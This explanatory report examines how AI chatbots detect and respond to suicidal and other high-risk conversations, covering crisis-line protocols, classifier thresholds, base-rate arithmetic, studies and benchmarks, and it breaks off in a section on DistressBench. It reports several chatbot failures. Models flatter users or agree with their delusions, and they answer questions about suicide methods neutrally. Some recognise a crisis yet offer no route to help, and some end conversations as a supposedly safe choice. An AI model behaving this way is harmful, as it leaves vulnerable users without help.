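# How AI chatbots fail to intervene, hand over or stop in dangerous conversations

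## What a dangerous conversation calls for

AI chatbots are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. They include general assistants such as ChatGPT and companion apps such as Replika, which act as a friend, partner or character. Most of what people type into them is harmless, but some people say that they want to die, that they mean to hurt somebody, that the television is sending them messages, or that their chest has hurt for an hour. A high-risk conversation is one in which the user's words suggest a serious danger to the user or to someone else.

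Companies have added safeguards for these conversations, including software that looks for signs of danger, advice to call a helpline, and limits on the chat itself. These safeguards do not always work. Several families have sued, alleging that a chatbot contributed to a relative's suicide. Some companies dispute the claims, and others have agreed to settle.

In an invented case, a student opens a general-purpose chatbot late on a Sunday and writes that she has failed a course and sees no point in resitting it. The chatbot offers a revision timetable. She answers that her parents would be better off without the cost of her. Twenty minutes later she adds that she would be happy not to wake up tomorrow. Towards midnight she writes that she has decided how to do it and that it will be Thursday, when her flatmate is away. She asks for help with a note asking her sister to take the cat.

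Her messages call for several protective steps. A person or a piece of software has to notice the danger and assess how serious and how close it is. The chatbot's replies have to change, and the student needs a route to human help. If she cannot keep herself safe, other people need to know. The chat may have to be limited, paused or ended, and someone should check on her afterwards. Crisis counsellors do not follow these steps in a fixed order, because risk can rise and fall within one conversation, but there is an established practice for each step.

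### Noticing, and asking outright

The student states a plan only in her last message, but her earlier messages also contained warning signs. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes how people can come to want to die when they believe both that they are a burden on others and that they no longer belong among them. The student's remark about her parents' money expresses the feeling of being a burden, but it contains no word that a keyword filter would catch.

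In a chatbot, noticing depends on a trigger, the event that sets off a protective step. A trigger may be a stated plan or a score from a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The threshold is the level of apparent risk at which the trigger fires. If the company sets the threshold at a stated plan, the chatbot keeps giving the student revision advice until the student states one, near midnight.

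Trained people ask about suicide directly, because many people will not raise it unprompted. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* offers some evidence from software that reads written answers. The program tended to miss suicidal thoughts, and its estimates of who needed support improved significantly once people had also answered an explicit question about suicide. Part of that improvement is probably an artefact, because the program was measured against the judgements of therapists who had just assessed suicidality themselves. Even so, a chatbot that only scans what users volunteer has less information than a counsellor who asks.

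There is little evidence that asking people about suicide gives them the idea. The Columbia Lighthouse Project's *FAQ* cites a review of 13 papers published from 2001 to 2014, none of which found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts after such questions. In a 2005 study of high school students, the questions lowered distress among those who were depressed. The project has an interest in this conclusion because it promotes a set of screening questions, but the free-text paper draws the same conclusion from later reviews.

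### From thinking to planning

Those screening questions are the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*. The short version asks whether, in the past month, a person has:

1. wished to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up;
2. had actual thoughts of killing themselves;
3. thought about how they might do it;
4. had some intention of acting on the thoughts;
5. started to work out the details, and intended to carry out the plan.

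A sixth question, on behaviour, is whether the person has ever done, started or prepared anything to end their life and, if so, whether that was within the past three months. Anyone who answers no to the second question goes straight to the sixth. The scale separates ideation (thinking about suicide) from planning (having a method, means or time in mind).

Clinics turn the answers into a level of risk. *Piloting a Peer Support Program for Patients Who Screen Positive* counted a yes to the third question, or to the sixth for something more than three months ago, as moderate risk. It counted a yes to the fourth or fifth, or to the sixth for something recent, as high risk. Under this scheme, the student's wish not to wake up puts her at low risk. Her message about Thursday, sent the same evening, puts her at high risk if she confirms that she means it.

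Grading suicide risk lets people match their response to its severity. The Columbia Lighthouse Project asks users of the scale not to treat low or moderate risk like high risk. It says an outpatient referral is enough for the lower levels, while high risk needs safety precautions and further assessment. In its experience, only 1 to 2% of the people screened need more acute care, even among groups such as veterans with a psychiatric diagnosis. A chatbot that responds the same way to every mention of suicide does not make this distinction.

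None of this predicts who will die. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. They also report that clinicians disagree about whether to assign risk levels at all, since people labelled "low-risk" may act on thoughts they never voiced, and a "high-risk" label may lead to needless harm in the mental health system. How to ask is also disputed. *Predicting short-term suicide risk* rejects the yes-or-no questionnaire in favour of a patient, empathic exploration of the thoughts, how often they intrude and whether the person feels in control of them. The scale is probably more useful for deciding what to ask next and how firmly to act than for predicting suicide. A chatbot can use it that way, though the wording around the questions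 matters as much as the questions themselves.

### Responding

A person in acute crisis thinks differently from the same person a few days later. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, interviewed in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), describes thoughts that spiral and narrow to escaping pain, making it hard to recall past resilience or feel hope for the future. She advises chatbot makers to have the chatbot first find out whether the person is planning to act today or has thoughts that come and go, and match its reply to that. For someone in acute danger, she would have the chatbot focus on getting them through the next ten minutes, offer to connect them to a crisis line, and suggest calming steps in the meantime. The more distressed the person is, the more firmly the chatbot should steer them towards human help.

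With more time, clinicians work with the person to write a safety plan. It lists the person's own warning signs, things that help them cope, people they can turn to, emergency contacts, and ways to keep the means of suicide out of easy reach. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that "call 988", the US crisis line, is not a safety plan. For the student, a plan might name the sister she already wants to write to.

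People with no clinical training can do much of this. Mental Health First Aid, a course for the general public, teaches five actions: assess for risk of suicide or harm, listen without judging, give reassurance and information, encourage professional help, and encourage self-help and other support. Another programme, QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer), trains ordinary people as "gatekeepers" who ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and direct them to it. Before a Partnership on AI workshop in March 2026, one participant asked whether chatbots might be gatekeepers of this sort rather than emergency services.

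The gatekeeper standard seems the fairest one for a general assistant. It requires far less than therapy but more than giving out a phone number. However, the comparison overstates what a chatbot can do because, unlike a human gatekeeper, it can't sit with the student until someone else arrives.

### Handing over, and sending help without consent

A handoff moves the user from the chatbot to human help. A "warm" handoff connects the user directly to a helper, while a "cold" one only gives them a number or link. The *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* from the Jed Foundation, a US charity for young people's mental health, calls for warm handoffs from every company whose AI serves young people. Escalation, by contrast, means passing a case to a person or body with more power to act, such as a supervisor or an ambulance service, whether or not the user agrees.

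Crisis lines have detailed rules for escalation. The 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024* (2024) tells counsellors on the national US line, reached by calling or texting 988, to work with the caller first and to send emergency services without consent only as a last resort. That is allowed only when a suicide attempt is already under way, or when the person is at imminent risk and remains unwilling or unable to secure their own safety after the counsellor has tried to calm the situation and find a less invasive option. In either case, the counsellor must request help. 988 Lifeline (2024) also told its centres to look for local alternatives before calling 911.

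Such dispatches are rare. Fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services, according to the 988 Lifeline's *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters*. More than half of those dispatches happen with the caller's consent, so under 1% of calls lead to one without it. Crisis Text Line (2020), a US text-message service, judged fewer than 1% of its conversations to involve imminent risk. Its counsellors calmed 60% of those, and the other 40% ended in what it calls an active rescue, about 28 a day. Crisis Text Line's figures are self-reported and several years old.

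Some people think even that is too many. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem with 988* (2024), which draws on surveys and interviews with people who had sought help, calls for an end to all interventions without consent. The 988 Lifeline accepts that contact with emergency services can be traumatic and dangerous for some callers. The disagreement is over whether the lives saved by unwanted rescues outweigh the injuries they cause and the harm of deterring people from seeking help. Dispatch figures cannot settle it because they do not count people who never call for fear that the police will come.

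### Ending and following up

A crisis counsellor normally ends a conversation once the person is safe for the moment and knows what to do next. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that an AI system may harm a user in crisis just by cutting the conversation short, because doing so abandons them.

Disengagement is a deliberate end, pause or limit that the system places on a conversation. It differs from withdrawal, in which the chatbot's replies become colder, without anyone having planned it, as a user discloses more risk. The user might experience the two in much the same way.

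Follow-up matters because most suicidal crises are brief and can return. The methods Whiteside urges AI developers to borrow include "Caring Contacts", short supportive messages that a service sends after the crisis has passed. The obvious time to send the student one is before Thursday.

### When the danger is of another kind

Suicide has the best-developed protocols, and the chain changes shape for other dangers.

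If a user threatens someone else, the person most at risk is not in the chat and cannot be questioned. The assessment should then focus on whether the user has a specific target, a means and a time. Alerting others becomes a higher priority, as it does for therapists, who in many US states must warn or protect a likely victim. The user may also have strong reasons to refuse a handoff.

Delusions and mania can be harder to notice, because the user may feel well, even wonderful, and report no danger. A trained helper neither argues with a delusional belief nor agrees with it, pays attention to fear and lost sleep, and tries to involve someone who knows the person. Chatbots are at particular risk of agreeing because they tend to flatter users. Saltz and Leibowicz add that a chatbot's memory can carry a delusion from one conversation into the next. With delusions or mania, the length of the chat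 can itself be part of the problem, so a pause may make sense much earlier than it would for the student.

Someone with signs of a heart attack, a stroke or an overdose needs the emergency number in the first line of the reply, and anything else can wait until they have called. A warm opening paragraph, which might help the student, would delay the call.

### What a chatbot lacks, and what it has

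Unlike a crisis line, a chatbot lacks several things that the later steps depend on. A counsellor following Mental Health Minnesota's *988 policies and procedures* builds a relationship with the caller and, without alienating them, gathers identifying details such as name and address. A chatbot usually doesn't have the user's name or address unless the user types them. The company may hold an email address and a rough location from the internet connection, but an ambulance crew needs an exact address.

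A chatbot in a text chat also cannot see the person or hear slurred speech. Crisis Text Line works without sight or sound too, so this limit does not rule out helping someone. Not knowing the person's history may matter more, because past attempts and self-injury are the strongest predictors of later suicide, and most AI systems have no record of them.

Unlike chatbots, clinicians also accept a duty of care, with enforceable legal limits on when and how they must act. A chatbot has no colleague to consult, either. At Crisis Text Line, clinical supervisors oversee all the volunteers' conversations and decide when to send emergency help.

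The chatbot does have the conversation. In Samaritans' *AI Chatbots* (2026), a briefing from the British suicide prevention charity, a panel of people with lived experience said that chatbots are always available and private, and can feel less judgmental, which makes it easier to open up. Some called them "better than nothing", especially out of hours. The briefing also warns that chatbots may miss a crisis or misread how urgent it is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of those people have told nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who, before she died, confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend.

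These strengths and weaknesses both come from the chatbot's inability to send anyone to help. Many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear forced hospitalisation, so a listener without that power is safer to tell. If a company lets its chatbot alert others, it may save some users but keep others from confiding in it. Nobody yet knows how large each group would be.

### An unsettled standard

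Companies have no agreed protocol to follow, so they have improvised. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* (June 2026) sorts their measures into six common types of intervention, ranging from helpline referrals to therapeutic techniques such as "grounding", which uses the senses to bring attention back to the present. The paper draws on what company representatives said at the March workshop, held at OpenAI's offices, and on the organisation's own analysis. It does not establish how well any of these measures work.

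The spread is easiest to see company by company. Saltz and Leibowicz compiled these published measures as of February 2026:

| Company | Published measures on suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Classifier that triggers a crisis banner; automated audits for replies that agree with hopeless thoughts |
| DeepSeek | No stated policy found |
| Google (Gemini) | Safety filter; redirects high-probability prompts to crisis resources without continuing the conversation |
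| Meta (Llama) | Filter model and banners that outside developers may enable or leave off |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Empathic validation, grounding exercises, helpline access |
| xAI (Grok) | Ban on promoting self-harm; crisis resources, reportedly inconsistent |

Google's and OpenAI's entries both call for giving the user the number, but Google's treats ending the conversation as the safe choice, while OpenAI's favours continuing it. Published policy also doesn't always match what chatbots do. The primer reproduces a Gemini reply from the same month that answers a question about self-harm with a page of coping techniques. Among the companies it covers, the primer identified none that connected users directly to human support or reported self-harm cases to the police.

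It is still unsettled whether a chatbot should actively continue a conversation with a user in crisis, and whether it should do anything beyond linking to a crisis line. Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* lists both questions among its workshop's topics. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports an expert view that a chatbot's job is to establish a relationship between the person in distress and another human being, but Partnership on AI notes that some users prefer talking to the AI, so they may not want a handoff. Outside standards for self-harm and suicidality are still being developed. Youth AI Safety Institute's *A new partnership with Crisis Text Line to develop AI safety standards* announces work on them, starting from the observation that young people's distress often emerges indirectly.

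### Absent, late, ineffective

Even without an agreed standard, we can say that a protective step fails when it is absent, late or ineffective. All three failures are possible in the example of the student on Sunday night.

A step is absent if the chatbot never takes it, as when it writes a note about the cat and wishes her a good week. A chatbot can also recognise the danger and still omit a step. For example, it might express alarm at her plan but offer no way to get help. The recognition-action gap is the share of conversations in which a model recognises the crisis but omits a step that clinicians specified.

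A step is late if it comes after the moment when it could have done the most good. Suppose a user talks about not waking up, but the chatbot gives her a helpline number only much later, once she has named Thursday as the day she will kill herself. A direct question earlier might have brought out her suicidal thoughts before they became a plan. Detecting lateness takes a multi-turn test, which runs over several exchanges, and a judgement made beforehand about which message should have been enough to prompt the step. A test that grades a chatbot's answer to one alarming question cannot detect it.

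A step is ineffective when the chatbot takes it on time but it does not help the user. The chatbot may give a helpline number for another country, or repeat a number four times after the user has said she will not phone anyone. Overreaction can also be ineffective. If a threat to involve the police makes her close the window, the intervention has failed as surely as if the chatbot had not noticed the danger. This failure is the hardest to establish from a transcript, because a reply can meet every criterion on a clinician's list and still leave her alone with her plan. Someone has to find out what she did next, and a click on a helpline link does not show whether she spoke to anyone.

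## How warning signs are detected and thresholds set

A chatbot company can look for danger in several ways. The language model that writes the replies may detect it in the user's words. Separate classifiers can score the user's messages or the model's draft replies. The company can also estimate users' ages and apply stricter rules to those who are probably children, and it can route a worrying message to a different model. OpenAI has used all of these methods in ChatGPT.

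### The model's own reading

A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, up to a length limit, and can respond to warning signs without a separate detection system. If the training has worked, it is more likely to answer a remark about not wanting to wake up with support than with a revision timetable. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to refuse to give self-harm instructions, acknowledge the user's feelings and steer the user towards help. The models should refer anyone who expresses suicidal intent to 988 in the US, Samaritans in the UK or a helpline directory elsewhere.

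Because the model works from the whole conversation, it can in principle pick up hints that no single message contains. But its threshold comes from training, and engineers have no score to read or setting to adjust. They can only find the threshold by trying many messages and looking at the replies.

Role-play trials suggest that warning signs must be fairly explicit before chatbots respond to them. Mpathic, a Seattle company, tested six major models with 300 role plays about suicide. Fifty licensed clinicians designed the role plays, which were each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that the models generally handled explicit risk better than less clear cases. They did less well on eating disorders, where users may present the danger as dieting, discipline or fitness. AI labs pay Mpathic to improve their models, so it has a commercial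 interest in the subject.

In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically tells ChatGPT he has realised he is invincible and can drive around the clock. The company said ChatGPT might not recognise this as dangerous and could reinforce the belief by being curious about it. The message contains no words of distress. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later training to catch signs that build up gradually, with a second model writing short safety notes about earlier chats. However, that work covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

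### Classifiers and their scores

A classifier takes in a piece of text and returns a score, often between 0 and 1, for how strongly the text resembles the examples of danger in its training data. Any score above the company's threshold triggers an action.

Suppose, with invented scores, that a classifier gives the student's remark about her parents' money 0.15, her wish not to wake up 0.6 and her plan for Thursday 0.97. With a threshold of 0.9, the alarm is not raised until she mentions the plan, shortly before midnight. With a threshold of 0.5, it is raised when she says she would be happy not to wake up. A threshold of 0.1 would catch the remark about money, but it would also flag many students who only feel guilty about their fees.

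Companies respond to warning signs in different ways. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a suicide and self-harm classifier that brings up a banner in its chatbot, Claude. The banner offers helplines and a short digital safety plan, according to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*. OpenAI also runs classifiers on what ChatGPT writes and automatically blocks replies that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and people who have not logged in.

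Checking the reply and checking the user's message solve different problems. A filter on replies can stop dangerous instructions, but it would not catch a harmless, inadequate reply such as the revision timetable.

OpenAI has acknowledged that some content got past its filters, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe it was, and said it was tuning the thresholds. Lowering a threshold can catch dangerous text that consistently scores a little too low, though it also causes more false alarms. Tuning does not solve the problem if the classifier gives some dangerous messages lower scores than harmless ones.

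Anthropic has separate procedures for concerns that come from user reports or third-party referrals rather than from detection software. Under these procedures, it assesses how specific and imminent the suicide risk is.

### Estimating the user's age

Age prediction determines which set of rules applies to a user, not whether a conversation is dangerous. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the model's inputs: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about.

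If the model estimates that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT reduces their exposure to depictions of self-harm, graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. When the company is unsure of someone's age, it applies the safer settings. An adult mistaken for a teenager can correct the error by sending a selfie to an identity-checking service.

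ChatGPT's age detection makes errors in both directions. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adult subscribers stuck in the teenage version. An adult mistaken for a minor faces some annoyance and has to provide a photograph, which is a fair reason to lean towards caution.

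Errors also compound when one safeguard depends on another. A rule for distressed minors works only if the company correctly identifies both age and distress. If age prediction identifies 88% of minors, a distress detector catches 95% of real cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, the rule will miss about one distressed minor in six.

### Sending the message to another model

In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had picked. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) attributes the choice to the company's tests, in which these models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to trick.

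In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that in testing the router judged each message separately and switched models only temporarily. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Under this design, a user could get a careful answer to one message and then an answer from the ordinary model if the next message looked harmless by itself.

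The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports, citing WIRED, that OpenAI removed the router for most users, those on the free and $5 plans, about four months after GPT-5 came out. This also ended distress routing for them, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI defaults free users to cheapest model to cut back on costs* also noted. OpenAI said that these users preferred the standard chat experience and that the new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety benchmarks. A source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Reasoning models also cost more to run.

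OpenAI's safety argument may well be right, since a better default model helps everyone, including people whose distress the router would have missed. But the change removed a second safeguard for the users who had paid least, and it shows that whether a company keeps a detector can depend on the expense and delay its false alarms cause.

### ChatGPT Health and the upside-down alarm

The clearest evidence of a detector going wrong comes from a test of ChatGPT Health, a tool for medical questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) summarises the study, which Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine published in *Nature Medicine*. They wrote 60 clinical scenarios across 21 specialties, from minor complaints to emergencies. Three doctors set the correct urgency of each, using guidelines from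 56 medical societies. The team then ran every scenario under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 interactions. The conditions varied such things as the patient's race and sex, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had insurance.

The tool handled textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions well, but overall it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

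The researchers also found that the banner linking users to crisis lines appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when a person described how they intended to hurt themselves. heise online's *ChatGPT Health* reports that the banner appeared reliably for vague, passive statements about suicide, but usually failed to appear when a fictional patient stated a concrete plan and also supplied normal laboratory results. The medical data may have made the message look like a routine health query, but the researchers could not confirm this because they saw only the tool's output.

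If an alarm scores vague remarks higher than stated plans, moving the threshold won't fix it. Any threshold low enough to catch the plans also catches the vague remarks, and raising it loses the plans first. The triage tool had a similar problem. It made large errors on both emergencies and minor complaints, whereas a tool that was merely too relaxed would have underrated emergencies but rated minor complaints correctly.

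OpenAI told Pulse Today, a British publication for doctors, that it welcomed independent research and continually updates the model, but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. That objection is partly fair, since real patients can answer follow-up questions. The 960 interactions also came from only 60 distinct cases, so the 52% is based on fairly few different emergencies. Neither point explains why a stated plan would make a crisis banner less likely.

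### Recognising a crisis and answering as if there were none

In a larger study, *Between Help and Harm* (2026), Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues separated detection from response. They collected about 239,000 user messages from 12 public datasets of counselling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations. They defined six kinds of crisis: thoughts of suicide, self-harm, acute anxiety, thoughts of violence, drug or alcohol problems (including withdrawal), and dangerous risk-taking. Four experts, with backgrounds in mental health or lived experience of it, and three language models then labelled 206 messages.

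The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The experts averaged 0.553 with one another. The best model, OpenAI's small gpt-4o-mini, averaged 0.645 with the experts. A cheap model released in 2024 could therefore sort single messages about as consistently as trained people. Its higher score does not make it a better judge than they are, because a model can agree with the experts more than they agree among themselves if its labels fall near the middle of the panel.

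Any accuracy figure depends partly on opinion, because experts disagree about which messages are real cases. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another labelled it no crisis about half the time. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge replies to users in distress, they agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time.

Next, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues gave about 2,000 further messages to five models, three times each, and had gpt-4o-mini grade the 30,660 replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that psychologists and others on the team had written. The shares of replies with the lowest grade were:

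| Model | All messages | Self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 0.26% | 1.2% at most |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| llama-4-scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| grok-4-fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The first column looks reassuring mainly because 60% of the messages involved no crisis. The second shows how much the choice of model matters.

All five models had trouble with indirect messages, especially when users asked about methods without stating any intent. They tended to answer these questions neutrally and factually, with little or no attempt to assess the risk, even though models could label the same kind of message as a crisis when that was the task. This is a good argument for a separate classifier, because a model answering a question may fail to act on a warning sign it would have caught if its only task were to detect danger.

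The study's limits could bias its results in different directions. It gave each model a single message with no conversation history, and it left out the banners and filters found in consumer products. One of the five tested models also did the grading. Its grades were within one point of a human rater's 84% of the time, while two human raters were that close to each other 95% of the time. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

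### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if the danger is rare enough. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are real, depends on its sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags), its specificity (the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag) and the base rate (how common real cases are).

**Precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]**

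The top line counts the true alarms, and the bottom line adds the false ones.

The best-known base rates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

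A detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would catch 1.14 million of the 1.2 million people each week and miss 60,000. These rates are illustrative, since OpenAI gave neither figure for its own system. The detector would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 798.8 million people, or almost 8 million. Of the roughly 9.1 million flags, 12.5% would be correct.

A far smaller share of flags are real when the danger is rarer. For example, perhaps one user in a million has a serious and specific plan to attack others, which would be 800 users a week. The same detector would catch 760 of them among 8 million flags, so about one flag in 10,500 would be real. For even half of the flags to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless user in a million.

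Precision depends on the base rate but not on the number of users, since real and false alarms would double together if ChatGPT's audience doubled. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved and its users' behaviour changed. The estimates are also sensitive to small measurement errors. A method that wrongly counted one harmless user in a thousand would add about 800,000 people to the total, two-thirds as many as the 1.2 million.

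Test results can make a detector look more precise than it would be in use. In *Between Help and Harm*, about 40% of the test messages involved a crisis. On a set like this, about 98% of the assumed detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 12.5% among ChatGPT's users. A company that reports high precision should therefore also say what share of its test cases involved a crisis.

The arithmetic also changes if the detector scores messages instead of people. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. At that base rate, precision falls to about 4.5%. If each harmless message had a 1% chance of being flagged, and the errors were independent, someone who sent 20 harmless messages in a week would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

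### What the flags would cost in people

Companies could ask staff to check every flag. The table assumes that a reviewer spends five minutes on each one, that each flagged user needs only one review a week, and that the detector has the same 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity throughout. The five minutes is a guess, and a long conversation could easily take longer.

| Danger | Real cases a week | Flags a week | Share of flags that are real | Review hours a week |
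|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent (0.15%) | 1.2 million | 9.1 million | 12.5% | 761,000 |
| Possible psychosis or mania (0.07%) | 560,000 | 8.5 million | 6.2% | 711,000 |
| A danger affecting one user in a million | 800 | 8.0 million | 0.01% | 667,000 |

Reviewing the flags in the first row would take about 19,000 people working 40 hours a week. Even at one minute a flag, it would take 3,800. The third row would need nearly as many reviewers as the first, although it concerns 800 people instead of 1.2 million, because the reviewers would spend almost all their time on false alarms. They would need about 880 hours to find one real case.

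Raising specificity reduces the review work more than any other change. At 99.9% specificity, flags for suicidal planning fall to 1.9 million a week, and 59% of them are correct. Reviewing them would still take about 160,000 hours a week, or about 4,000 full-time reviewers. In 2025, OpenAI described the group that reviews threats to other people as a "small team".

A second check, applied only to people the first one flagged, can remove many of the false alarms. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would cut the 9.1 million flags to about 1.2 million, 93% of them real, but raise the number of missed cases from 60,000 to 117,000. In practice, the mistakes are probably related. For example, a novelist's draft of a suicide note could mislead both checks for the same reason.

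A second, easy check is for the chatbot to ask the user directly about suicide. This gives a novelist the chance to explain a draft, or a student the chance to say what she means. Some people will lie, so a denial should not switch off every other safeguard.

### What clinicians cannot predict either

So far a "real" case has meant someone who shows signs of suicidal planning or intent, whether or not they go on to die by suicide. Predicting these deaths is much harder, and clinicians are not good at it.

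The rarity of suicide also makes it hard to predict. Almost 50,000 people in the US died by suicide in 2022, or about one resident in 350,000 in an average week. Litman's figure of three or four suicides per hundred high-risk people within a couple of years is about a hundred times the rate in the general population. The high-risk label is therefore informative, but it is nearly always wrong as a prediction of death, because 96 or 97 of the hundred do not die by suicide in that time.

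Suicide is hard to predict partly because it is rare, but also because very many people who never kill themselves share the known risk factors, such as depression, heavy drinking and past attempts. Most of these factors change slowly, so they can help to show who is more vulnerable over a lifetime but are little help in judging whether the danger is tonight or next year. The crisis may last only hours, and some people conceal it. Good care also makes predictions harder to check, because when a person survives because somebody helped, the warning looks like a false alarm in the data.

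A chatbot company has plenty of text but usually doesn't know what happened to the user afterwards. Without that information, it can't train a classifier to predict deaths, only to reproduce people's judgements about which messages sound dangerous. Such a classifier is still useful, because everyone who is planning suicide needs help, not only the few who would die.

The more serious steps should therefore depend on what the user has said about a plan, means and time, and on how they answer when asked, rather than on a claimed probability of death. ChatGPT Health does not meet this standard, because its alarm becomes less likely to appear as the user's plan becomes more concrete.

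### Choosing where the alarm goes off

OpenAI says it faces a trade-off between precision and recall (also called sensitivity), and has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. How many it should tolerate depends on what happens when a conversation is flagged.

Let *B* be the harm that a step prevents, on average, when the danger is real, and *C* the harm it does when the danger is not. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, the step is worth taking when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. Rearranged, that gives the threshold:

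**Act when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)**

If showing a helpline banner needlessly does a thousandth of the harm that it prevents in a real case, the banner is worth showing whenever the chance of real danger is above about 0.1%. If needlessly sending an ambulance or the police to someone's home does a quarter of the harm that a warranted visit prevents, the chance has to exceed 20%. Both ratios are invented, and people who have been through a forced rescue might put the second much higher. With these values, an alarm that is right 12.5% of the time easily justifies the banner but not the visit.

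The seriousness of suicide does not by itself justify a low threshold for every step, because *B* depends on whether the step works. A banner that the user ignores prevents nothing, so a company that sets a very low threshold because banners do little harm may prevent few suicides by doing so. *C* can also grow. Someone who sees the same helpline number every time they mention a bad day may stop reading it, or stop mentioning bad days. An abrupt refusal can harm a bereaved person who wanted to talk about a brother's suicide.

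A company therefore needs several thresholds. A faint sign, such as the student's remark about her parents' money, justifies a gentle question. A wish not to wake up justifies asking directly about suicide, offering a helpline and switching to a more careful model if one is available. A plan with a set day justifies much firmer efforts to bring in another person. Steps that override the user's wishes or expose a private conversation need the strongest evidence, and OpenAI refers cases to the police only for imminent threats of serious physical harm to others.

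The chatbot is also more likely to get another chance after missing a sign at the lower levels. If it overlooks the student's remark about money, it can still catch the risk when she talks about not waking up. If it misses the risk after she has named Thursday and asked for help with the note, there may be no later message in which to catch it.

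## What chatbots do after recognising a crisis

Recognising a crisis protects the user only if the chatbot then responds usefully, and often it does too little. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

Many safety tests miss this failure because they check only whether a model refuses a dangerous request. A model could refuse to help the student with her note without telling her where to get help before Thursday. Two benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) from October 2026 assess what the reply contains instead. One compares the models behind many chatbots, and the other compares general assistants with companion apps.

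### How DistressBench scores a reply

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells training data and testing services to AI developers. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages, which cover 23 kinds of problem, including suicidal thoughts, planning, the aftermath of an attempt, psychosis, eating disorders, grief and loneliness. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others. The model being tested writes every reply, but only its last one counts towards the score.

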